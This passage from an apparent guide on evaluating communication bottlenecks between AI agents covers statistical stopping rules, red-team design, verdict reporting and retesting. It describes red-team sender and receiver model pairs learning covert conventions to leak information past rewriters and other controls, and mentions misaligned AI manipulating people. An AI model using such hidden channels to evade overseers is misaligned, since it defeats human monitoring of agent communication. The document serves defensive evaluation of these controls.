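To support a claim of robustness, the evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that accuracy is 30% or more. If there is too little data to reject it, the claim remains unproven. This is a one-sided form of equivalence testing, which drug companies use to show that a generic medicine performs like the original.

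The number of trials depends on the true accuracy a. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of passing a bottleneck at 30%, and wants an 80% chance of passing one at a, the test needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × a(1 − a) / (0.30 − a)²

trials. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| True accuracy | Trials needed to rule out 30% |
|---|---|
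| 25% | 460 |
| 27% | 1,350 |
| 28% | 3,100 |
| 29% | 12,700 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of trials needed, and an exact calculation for the first row gives about 500. With 500 trials, a pair can be cleared only if the receiver is right at most 132 times, or 26.4%. A pair that leaks a little, but less than the tolerance, takes many more trials to clear than one that leaks nothing.

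These figures assume the baseline is known to be 25%. If the evaluator has to measure it with a blinded sender, both measurements are uncertain, and each condition needs about 930 trials.

Physicists treat failed searches similarly. *Detection methods for stochastic gravitational-wave backgrounds* explains how to set an upper limit on signal strength when a search finds no signal. The 90% limit is the smallest strength that would give a result at least as large as the observed one in 90% of repeated experiments. A failed search therefore rules out only signals it would probably have detected.

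### Counting pairs instead of messages

Testing one pair for longer measures its accuracy more precisely but shows very little about other pairs. If a sender and receiver finish training without a convention, they will keep failing however many messages they exchange. After 10,000 trials, the evaluator knows that pair's accuracy to within about one percentage point, but another pair trained with a different random seed might reach 90%. Claude Opus 5 pairs varied this much in Dineen and colleagues' games.

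When several pairs take part, an evaluator who wants their average accuracy can calculate how many independent trials the data are worth. If each pair completes m trials, and ρ is the correlation between two trials from the same pair, N trials in total are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ten pairs complete 500 trials each and ρ is 0.05. The 5,000 trials are worth only about 190. Letting the pairs continue forever would raise this to 200 at most, so the only way to learn much more is to train more pairs.

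Pairs are independent if they start from fresh random seeds and none uses anything learned from another. Five pairs that start from the same successful pair share its convention, so they are closer to one attempt than to five. The same is true of pairs whose prompts the red team improved after watching earlier pairs fail.

Each pair also needs more trials as the number of pairs grows. If every pair's true accuracy is 25% and each has an 80% chance of passing its own test, the chance that ten pairs all pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,000 trials per pair, or about 1,400 per pair if there are 59 pairs. Trials usually take little compute once a pair has finished training, so they rarely account for most of the compute used.

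### The limit after zero successes

Suppose the red team trains ten independent pairs and none exceeds 30% accuracy. If a share π of all pairs trained this way would exceed 30%, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − π)¹⁰. That chance is 5% when π is 26% and smaller when π is larger, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the share is at most 26%.

For n pairs, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

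In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and use it to choose a trial's size. For example, up to 31% of patients who receive an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin may permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

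An evaluator can plan a red-team exercise in the same way:

| Pairs trained, none successful | 95% upper limit on the share that would succeed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |

The last column shows a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − π is close to −π when π is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

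The limit is the highest share that fits the data, so it can be far above the true share. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety, where regulators call for the rule of three when no trial participant had a particular side effect. The result can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After ten failures, the evaluator has not ruled out that a quarter of pairs would succeed, but the failures don't suggest that a quarter would.

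It is hard to show that something rare is absent, because a small sample will usually contain none of it whether or not it exists. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* accounted for this in a search for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue, and the number of candidates with adequate support for their absence from normal tissue fell from 981 to 8. Similarly, a convention that only one pair in 50 discovers will be missing from most sets of ten pairs.

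According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, readers of a trial that recorded no side effects should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These questions matter as much for red teams. A team with a fixed budget can reach 59 pairs by cutting each training run short. If all 59 stopped on the early, flat part of an S-shaped training curve, they would all stay within the tolerance, and the 5% limit would apply only to pairs with that little training.

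### Estimating the chance of a new route

The zero-success limit counts each run only as a success or a failure. Red-team runs often reveal more, because some find routes that carry too little information to exceed the tolerance or that the designers can close. The evaluator then wants to know how likely the next run is to find another route.

Software testers also have to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how much risk of an undiscovered flaw was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

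*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. An ecologist who surveys the insects in a rainforest will never catch every species, but the catch gives some idea of how many are missing. If most species in the sample turned up many times, few are likely to remain, but if many turned up only once, there are probably many more. In a fuzzing campaign, each generated input is like a captured insect, and the program behaviour it triggers is like the insect's species.

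The Good–Turing estimate expresses this idea as a number. If n runs have found f₁ routes that appeared in exactly one run each, the estimated chance that the next run finds a new route is

f₁ / n.

Suppose 200 red-team runs found ten routes, two of which appeared in only one run each. The estimate is 2/200, or 1%. The other eight routes do not affect the estimate, however often they appeared.

If each run finds a given route with probability p, the chance that exactly one of n runs finds it is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the first n − 1 runs miss the route and the last one finds it. If each run finds at most one route, adding this up over all routes gives the chance that the last run finds a new one. This is why f₁/n is correct on average for the final run of the batch, and almost correct for the next.

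The same counts help decide whether more runs are worthwhile. Böhme estimates the number of undiscovered species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If one of the ten routes appeared twice, the estimate is 2²/2, or two undiscovered routes. A related formula predicts that another 200 runs would find 1.3 of them on average and reduce the chance of finding a new route in the run after that to about 0.4%. These estimates are rough because the counts are so small.

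### How much the 1% estimate guarantees

An estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong in a particular case. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove an error bound that holds whatever the probabilities of the different routes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of a discovery exceeds the estimate by no more than

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n).

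With 200 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the 1% estimate guarantees only that the true chance is below about 37%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 255,000 runs.

Stronger assumptions about the routes would give a tighter margin, but the evaluator may have no basis for them. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts (2014)* cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that, without such assumptions, no estimator of the missing probability can guarantee a small relative error, even with unlimited data.

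A second batch of runs gives a better guarantee for less work. The evaluator freezes the list of known routes after the first 200 runs, then makes 59 more with the same procedure. If none of these finds a route not on the list, the zero-success calculation applies, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that the next run has less than a 5% chance of finding one. If the second batch has 299 runs instead of 59, the limit is 1%. This holds however the probability is spread across the routes not yet found.

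If the red team has found no routes, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Böhme avoids this by counting something more common than faults, such as inputs that reach a new part of the program. An input that reveals the first fault would also count as new behaviour, so the chance of new behaviour is at least as large as the chance of a fault.

Red teams can count the strategies that pairs attempt, whether or not they work. If 30 of 200 runs each tried a strategy that no other run tried, the chance that the next run tries something new is about 15%. In that case the team has not run out of ideas, although none has worked so far. To keep the comparison valid, the evaluator should also count the first success of a familiar strategy as new, because a later pair may carry out an old idea better.

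One run may also find several linked routes. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the first run of a program covers 23 pieces of code. All 23 have appeared exactly once, so the standard estimate of the probability that the next run covers new code is 23, which is impossible. They instead count the runs that cover code that no other run covered. In their tests on real programs, waiting for the standard estimate to fall below a threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as waiting for theirs. If a single red-team run finds five routes through the same shared file, the evaluator should count one run instead of five routes.

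Any version of the estimate is also limited to what the search can reach and what the evaluator's check can recognise. Böhme gives the example of a phone app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low, which a fuzzer can't find if it can't simulate a low battery. If a pair passes the payload by a route that the check does not record, the run looks like a failure.

### When the search learns as it goes

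The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution. A pair may learn during its own training without breaking this assumption, because the whole training run counts as one draw. The assumption fails when later runs build on the results of earlier ones, as they do in any sensible red team.

Suppose a team makes 180 runs with its first method, then 20 with a better one. If the two routes seen only once both come from the last 20 runs, the estimate is 2/200, or 1%, for the whole series and 2/20, or 10%, for the method the team now uses.

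Modern fuzzers improve in a similar way. In greybox fuzzing, the tool keeps inputs that reach new code and generates further inputs from them, so its chance of finding a particular fault rises over time. Böhme's preliminary experiments in *STADS* suggested that the ecological estimates still worked reasonably well for such a tool. Three years later, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive searches substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer before the risk fell to the estimated level.

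Corrections for this bias remain crude. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators during 24-hour greybox campaigns on eight programs. The first restarts its count whenever the search changes, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. The other two combine separate estimates for the inputs that the fuzzer has kept, and their results were about 70 and 33 times too high on average. An overestimate wastes an evaluator's time, but an underestimate could lead them to approve a bottleneck that fails.

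Another proposal is to wait until the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. If all species are equally common, this happens when each has appeared about twice on average, and from then on the number seen once should be at least as large as the number still missing. Supporters of the rule argue that by then the search should have little left to learn from its own results. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) have published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, but no results. They warn that the bias may shrink, level off or increase again during a campaign, so the rule isn't yet a safe basis for stopping a red team.

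Instead of correcting the estimate, a red team can take the simpler option of separating exploration from measurement. During exploration, the team can learn from every run and change anything. It then freezes the best procedure, including prompts, rewards and training length, and makes a batch of new runs with fresh seeds. The evaluator applies the Good–Turing estimate and the zero-success limit only to that batch. If the team has a new idea partway through, it finishes the batch first, then tries the idea or starts another batch.

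### Why the stopping point must not depend on the results

Even if every trial is independent, an evaluator can get a misleading result by stopping when the results look good. Suppose the receiver's true accuracy is exactly 30%, so the bottleneck should not pass. A single test at the 5% level will pass it by mistake 5% of the time. If the evaluator tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first passing result, the chance of a mistaken pass rises to about 13%, and with ten tests it rises to about 17%. An evaluator who kept testing indefinitely would eventually get a passing result.

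A red team can make the opposite mistake by stopping as soon as a pair's score goes above 30%, since the score may be due to luck. A team close to its deadline may also be tempted to end a training run just as accuracy starts to rise.

The simplest remedy is a fixed budget. Before the test, the evaluator writes down the number of pairs, the length of each training run and the number of trials, and then analyses the results once. This is easy to check afterwards, but it can waste effort when the answer becomes clear early.

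An evaluator who wants to check along the way can plan a few interim looks and use a stricter threshold at each than for a single test. Allowing a 1% risk at each of five looks keeps the total risk at or below 5%, but the test may need more data. A pair with 25% accuracy needs about 750 trials instead of 460 for an 80% chance of passing at the final look alone, although it may pass sooner.

Other methods allow a look after every trial. In the four-value example, the evaluator can start with a score of 1 and compare how well accuracies of 25% and 30% predict each guess. A correct guess multiplies the score by 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. A wrong guess multiplies it by 0.75/0.70, or 1.07. If the true accuracy is 30%, the average multiplier is

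0.30 × (0.25/0.30) + 0.70 × (0.75/0.70) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow, and at higher accuracies it tends to shrink. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and reject 30% as soon as it does, with no more than a 5% risk of error. If the true accuracy is 25%, this takes about 490 trials on average, roughly as many as the fixed test.

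This score works poorly for small leaks. If the true accuracy is above about 27.5%, the score tends to fall and will probably never reach 20. *Confidence sequences* apply the same principle to every possible accuracy. They give a new interval after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can stop whenever the upper end falls below 30%. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals because they have to remain valid no matter when the evaluator looks.

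The zero-success limit for pairs needs no such correction if a single success ends the test. The bottleneck passes only if 59 pairs in a row fail, and checking the results after each pair doesn't change the chance of that. The chance of a pass does rise if the evaluator dismisses a success and restarts the count. If 5% of pairs would succeed, each count has nearly a 5% chance of reaching 59 failures, so an evaluator who keeps restarting will eventually get a pass. If the designers change the bottleneck in response to a success, a new count is legitimate, but it can't include failures against the old version.

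### A stopping rule with four conditions

An evaluator can combine these checks with the calibration and training curves from earlier in the test. The red team stops searching when all four of the following conditions hold, with thresholds that the evaluator sets in advance:

| Condition | Possible threshold in the four-value example | What it misses alone |
|---|---|---|
| The detection limit is below the tolerance | The team finds a planted channel worth 4 points in 29 attempts out of 29 | A capable team may have spent too little time on the real bottleneck |
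| Budget curves are flat under more than one method | Doubling the training adds less than 1 point, both with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning on scripted examples | The curves may flatten above the tolerance, or every method may be stuck |
| The statistical limit is met | None of 59 independent pairs exceeds 30% accuracy | Weak or short runs pass easily |
| New routes have become rare | The Good–Turing estimate is at most 1%, and 59 further runs find nothing new | The team may have exhausted one kind of search and left others untouched |

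The first and third conditions depend on each other. In the earlier calibration example, the red team found a planted channel of 0.1 bits per message in only one attempt out of ten. If the real bottleneck had a leak that was equally hard to find, ten pairs would all miss it about 35% of the time. At that detection rate, the team would need 29 pairs for a 95% chance of finding the leak. If the team can never find leaks of that size, adding pairs will not help. Because planted channels may be easier to find than real ones, even 29 pairs may be too few.

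Splitting the pairs between training methods loosens the statistical limit for each method. Suppose 30 of the 59 pairs are trained by reinforcement learning and 29 on scripted examples. The 5% limit then applies to a roughly equal mixture of the two, while the limit for each method separately is almost 10%. An evaluator who wants a 5% limit for each method needs 59 pairs from each.

To limit costs, researchers can start with a few planted channels, which will show whether the red team is strong enough. There is little point in training dozens of pairs until it is. A small number of long runs can then show where the curves flatten, which sets the training length for the large batch of identical runs. That batch can supply the data for both the statistical limit and the count of new routes.

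If the claim concerns the best achievable rate, the team can also stop once one pair's accuracy is clearly above 30% on new trials, because that refutes the claim. If the budget runs out before all four conditions hold, the test has not shown that the bottleneck is robust, however few leaks the team found.

A 95% limit on pairs and a 1% chance of a new route do not combine into an overall level of confidence, because both describe what happens when the red team repeats its own procedures. Neither includes the chance that a different procedure would work. Böhme sets a similar condition for fuzzing, where the estimated risk applies to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

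Results from 59 pairs trained by reinforcement learning place no limit on how often pairs trained by an untried method could succeed. Pairs trained by a new method have to be counted separately, and even if the first ten all fail, up to 26% of pairs trained that way could still succeed. Software testing has a similar problem. *GitHub's Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that Exiv2, a software library that reads and edits the information stored with digital images, had been under continuous fuzzing for more than three years. The fuzzing uncovered several vulnerabilities, but other researchers still found new ones.

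## Reporting the verdict and deciding when to test again

The evaluator has to give a verdict once the search meets its stopping conditions or runs out of budget. Many people who rely on the verdict will never look at the training curves, so it has to include its limits.

### Three verdicts

A bottleneck has *failed* if at least one pair covered by the claim exceeds the tolerance by a route the claim also covers. To show this, the evaluator has to measure the pair's accuracy on new trials, find that the whole 95% interval for that accuracy lies above the limit, and run controls to confirm that the information came by that route.

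A bottleneck is *resistant within stated limits* if all four stopping conditions hold and the whole interval for the best pair is below the limit. The verdict has to name the models, the routes, the length of the agents' shared history, the training budget and the smallest leak the red team reliably finds.

In every other case the verdict is *undetermined*, and nobody has to argue for it. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has a similar rule. In the 2022 edition of its methodology, every verdict is inconclusive until the evaluator has grounds for a pass or a fail.

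The Common Criteria also ties a pass to the strength of the attacker. A product that resists attackers of "basic" ability can pass at that level even if a stronger attacker could break it, but the evaluator must report the weakness as a residual vulnerability. Similarly, if a red-team pair exceeds the tolerance only when trained with ten times the budget the claim specifies, the claim still holds, but the report should describe the pair.

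The same result can lead to different verdicts on different claims. If a red-team pair reaches 40% accuracy, a claim about the best achievable rate fails, but a claim about ordinary agents remains undetermined.

### When a weak red team finds nothing

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bottleneck leaks more than the tolerance. The red team would find such a leak 90% of the time, and it finds nothing. The chance of a leak is now

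(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the red team would find the leak only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 47%. The evaluator would know hardly more than before the test, so a verdict of "resistant" would mostly reflect the initial guess. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defences often look stronger than they are when researchers test them only against fixed attackers or ones with little computing power.

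A weak red team can still show that a bottleneck has failed. If a pair built in an afternoon reaches 60% on new trials, it doesn't matter that the team would have missed subtler leaks.

If the verdict is undetermined, the report should list the stopping conditions the test did not meet. If the red team missed most of the planted channels, the next step is to improve its methods. If it found them all but trained only ten pairs, training more pairs may be enough to reach a verdict.

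### A complete report

All the figures in the report below are invented. It covers a version of the four-value example in which ordinary software chooses the facts the sender must report. The sender writes them up, and a rewriter rewords the text before the receiver sees it.

| Item | Entry (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Claim | No pair built from Model A as sender and Model B as receiver, with the access and training described here, identifies the direction more than 30% of the time |
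| Tolerance | 5 points above the 25% expected by chance, fixed before the test |
| Message | One report of at most 100 tokens for each new direction |
| Routes tested | Wording, length and choice of meaning |
| Routes closed by design | Timing (the system releases reports on a fixed schedule) and memory (it clears the receiver's after each report) |
| Routes not tested | Error messages from a search tool; the code that resends failed reports |
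| Main pairs | 159 pairs, each trained by reinforcement learning from a new random seed, first without the rewriter and then with it on a rising share of reports |
| Other pairs | 20 fine-tuned on scripted conventions and 20 that were only prompted |
| Budget | 3,000 training steps per trained pair; four people for six weeks; 12,000 processor-hours in total |
| Effect of more training | Doubling the steps in ten runs of each training method added 0.3 points at most |
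| Detection limit | The team found a planted 2-point channel in 29 of 29 attempts and a 1-point channel in 11 of 29, with no false alarms in 10 systems without a channel |
| Pairs above 30% | None of the 159 main pairs, so with 95% confidence at most 1.9% of such pairs would exceed it; none of the 20 in each other group, for a limit of 14% |
| New strategies | One strategy appeared only once in the first 100 main runs, an estimated 1% chance of a new one; the other 59 runs added none |
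| Controls | 25.1% accuracy with a blinded sender; 24.9% with replaced reports |
| Best pair | 26.4% on 10,000 new trials (95% interval 25.5% to 27.3%), a bypass rate of 1.4 points (0.5 to 2.3) |
| Cross-play | Among the ten best pairs, 25.1% on average with unfamiliar partners; the best combination scored 26.6%, then 25.2% on new trials |
| Verdict | Resistant within the limits stated above |

The best pair leaks a little information. Its accuracy is reliably above 25% and returns to chance when the evaluator replaces the reports, so a summary should not say that no information gets through. The leak seems to depend on joint training, since it disappears with unfamiliar partners.

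The detection limit matters even though the best pair's rate is well within the tolerance. The red team might have missed a second route worth just under 2 points. Adding that to the top of the best pair's interval gives 4.3 points, still below the tolerance of 5. With a detection limit of 4 points, the total could have reached 6.3, and the verdict would have been undetermined.

Other small changes to the table would also change the verdict. If the best pair had scored 29.5% on the new trials, its interval would have run from 28.6% to 30.4%, and the evaluator would have needed more trials before deciding. If it had scored 32%, the bottleneck would have failed regardless of the other results in the table.

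People who see only one sentence of the report should still learn its main limits. That sentence could read, "Pairs of Model A and Model B, trained for 3,000 steps, stayed within the 5-point tolerance on the text of single reports; two other routes remain untested."

### Why the report needs so much detail

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, notes that a score alone can hide how much work went into producing it, and recommends showing how performance changes with the budget. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to tie their conclusions to criteria they set in advance and to record any unresolved disagreement about what the results mean. For example, if the designers think the planted channels were unrealistically easy to find, the report should include their objection.

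Untested routes need their own entry because readers may otherwise assume the test covered everything. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests several defences against attackers that know how each one works, and identifies the one defence that its budget did not allow it to test this way. Denamganaï publishes a list of the signals that the partner-outsider test cannot detect, even though the list could help agents evade the test, because the test is useful only if people know what it misses.

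Some details are too risky to publish, such as the convention a successful pair used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to list how they tried to elicit the model's best performance in each test. They may leave out details that could help someone defeat a safeguard if they share those details with at least one outside body, such as a government AI institute.

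### Results without their settings

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with the elicitation details. This is especially true of bottleneck tests. The GPT-5.6 Sol pairs described earlier were almost always right with the receiver's memory on and close to chance with it off, so either result would mislead someone who didn't know the memory setting.

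Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers, most of them published between 2022 and early 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They were able to extract the full text of about a quarter:

- 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation.
- 21.2% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.
- 1.18% (36 of 3,052) disclosed every setting that applied to the model.

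Meanwhile, an estimated 52.5% of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested.

The audit does not show that any of these papers reached a wrong conclusion, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know whether better settings would have changed the results. A language model extracted the data, and medicine was over-represented among the full texts. Still, the numbers are so low that an evaluator can't expect readers to find the settings unless the report states them prominently.

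Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small weaknesses in a test can combine. If nine settings each reduce performance by 5%, and their effects are independent, measured performance falls to 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model could do. A red team with nine such weaknesses would measure a 7-point leak as 4.4 points, which is within the 5-point tolerance. In practice, settings interact and can partly offset one another, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

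Reporting the settings also makes it easier to see when a result is out of date. Stronger encoding schemes have since outdated the 2023 paraphrasing figure. If that figure were reported without its settings, readers could mistake it for a general property of paraphrasers.

### What makes a result lapse

Certified security products raise a similar problem, because manufacturers keep changing them. *Assurance Continuity* (CCDB, 2021) sets out the Common Criteria's rules for this. If a change is minor, the developer shows that it does not affect the original findings, and the certificate stays in force. If it is major, an independent evaluator tests the product again, reusing whatever results still apply. An unchanged product may also need a new assessment when attackers have found new methods. The evaluator then mainly repeats the search for vulnerabilities.

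The rules distinguish the size of a change from the size of its effect. A change to one small part of a product can undermine the whole evaluation, while a widespread change may not affect it at all. For a bottleneck, the evaluator should therefore ask which entries in the report the change makes untrue:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model in either role | The red team used weaker models than the deployed system | The full test, including planted channels |
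| A different message format | The sanctioned content and the possible codes have changed | The full test, unless the new format only removes choices from the sender |
| A receiver that keeps its history, after a test in which it had none | No pair learned to use a history | The full test |
| A longer history, after a test with a shorter one | Accuracy may have continued to rise | Part: run new and existing pairs to the new length |
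| A new tool or shared storage | The list of routes is incomplete | Part: test the new route alone and together with the message |
| Joint training of the deployed agents | Cross-play results no longer describe them | Part: use self-play results and test the deployed agents |
| A new red-team method | The search may have missed something | Part: calibrate the new method and train pairs with it |

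The exception for message formats holds because the best achievable rate cannot rise if the sender could already send every message the new format allows and nothing else has changed. For example, replacing a free-text comment with a yes-or-no field doesn't require a new test if free text could already express the same answers.

Shared storage requires a full test if it lets the receiver keep notes from one report to the next, because the receiver then has a history. Joint training matters less if the original red-team pairs also trained together. The invented report's main result came from such pairs, so its verdict would still apply, but a claim that relied on the 25.1% cross-play average would no longer apply.

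Minor changes can also add up. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, tells developers to compare each new version with the originally certified one as well as with the last version. If six updates to a pair's prompts each raise the receiver's accuracy by 1 percentage point, comparing only with the last version would miss the total rise from 25% to 31%. Bug fixes need particular care because, as the CCDB notes, nobody can predict in general how far their effects will reach. For example, a patch to the code that resends failed reports might open a route that the original test didn't cover.

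A verdict should expire even if the designers change nothing, because red-team methods improve. The CCDB generally allows developers to keep updating a certified product for up to two years without a new evaluation, though national schemes can shorten the period. Two years is a long time in AI, where companies release new models every few weeks or months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. Six months would be a reasonable starting interval for retesting bottlenecks too, with an earlier retest after any of the changes in the table.

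### Testing a repaired bottleneck

After designers repair a failed bottleneck, they can run the successful pair again as a quick first check. If the pair still exceeds the tolerance, the bottleneck still fails. If it doesn't, the repair has broken that pair's convention, but another pair might find one that still works. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, for instance, pairs did much better against a rewriter when they had learned with it in place.

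Privacy research gives a similar example. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attacks that try to determine whether particular data was in a training set. Removing the most revealing tokens stopped an existing attack almost completely, cutting its AUC to 0.548 (0.5 is chance), but two attacks adapted to the change scored 0.653 and 0.694.

The evaluator should therefore train new pairs against the repaired bottleneck from the start, with at least the original budget. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used a similar design to test a guard for AI agents. The researchers reran their original attack procedure against the finished guard, with the same number of samples and rounds of refinement. The guard reduced the attack's success rate for all six kinds of risk, but the rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for one kind and only from 53.3% to 43.3% for another. Because the procedure was the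 same, the researchers could attribute the difference to the guard. After a bottleneck repair, the evaluator should likewise report each route separately, since an average could hide one that is still open.

Repeated repairs create a statistical problem. Suppose the designers try ten repairs, none of which works, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad bottleneck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one repair passes is

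1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The report should state how many versions failed before one passed, and the evaluator should confirm the final version with a new batch of pairs. A second red team also helps, because after several rounds the designers may have closed every route the first team tends to find and left others open.

### Using the verdict in a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A bottleneck test can support one step of that argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a type of claim in which safety holds only under specific constraints, and it counts red-teaming as empirical evidence. The verdict "resistant within stated limits" fits this type of claim, as long as the safety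 case repeats the limits.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sets out three premises for a related argument about AI systems that might manipulate the people around them. The estimated risk must be below a chosen threshold, the test must give an upper bound on the risk in deployment, and the red team's substitute for the AI system must be at least as capable as the system itself. The test result directly supports only the first premise, so the safety case needs either separate evidence for the other two or a margin large enough to cover a shortfall.

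For the bottleneck in the invented report, a safety case might need these premises:

| Premise | Support from the report |
|---|---|
| Red-team pairs stay within the tolerance | Direct, for the routes and budget tested |
| Ordinary agents leak no more than the red-team pairs | Indirect, from the use of the same models and the planted channels |
| The two untested routes carry nothing important | None |
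| A receiver that is right 30% of the time can do no serious harm | None; this depends on what the receiver can do with the direction |
| The deployed system still matches the tested one | None after the date of the test |
| Someone reads the permitted messages and can stop a harmful plan | None |

Even if a bottleneck forces agents to communicate where people can see them, they could still agree on something harmful in plain language if nobody reads the messages or has the authority to act on them.

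*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a stress test as an attempt to show that one assumption in a safety plan is false. If a red team tries and fails, the result gives some support to that assumption but none to the rest of the plan. The paper also warns that safety cases based on a model's inability to cause harm may soon stop applying as models improve. A case that relies on agents being unable to bypass a bottleneck has the same weakness, so it should specify which changes would require a new test.

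If the verdict is undetermined, a safety case has no basis for assuming that the bottleneck works. The designers can treat the receiver as if it knew the direction and rely on other safeguards, such as limiting which actions it can take without approval. They can do the same after a failed verdict. If the measured leak is small, they may also be able to argue that a higher tolerance would be safe, but they should justify the new tolerance by the harm the leak could do and say that they changed it after the test.
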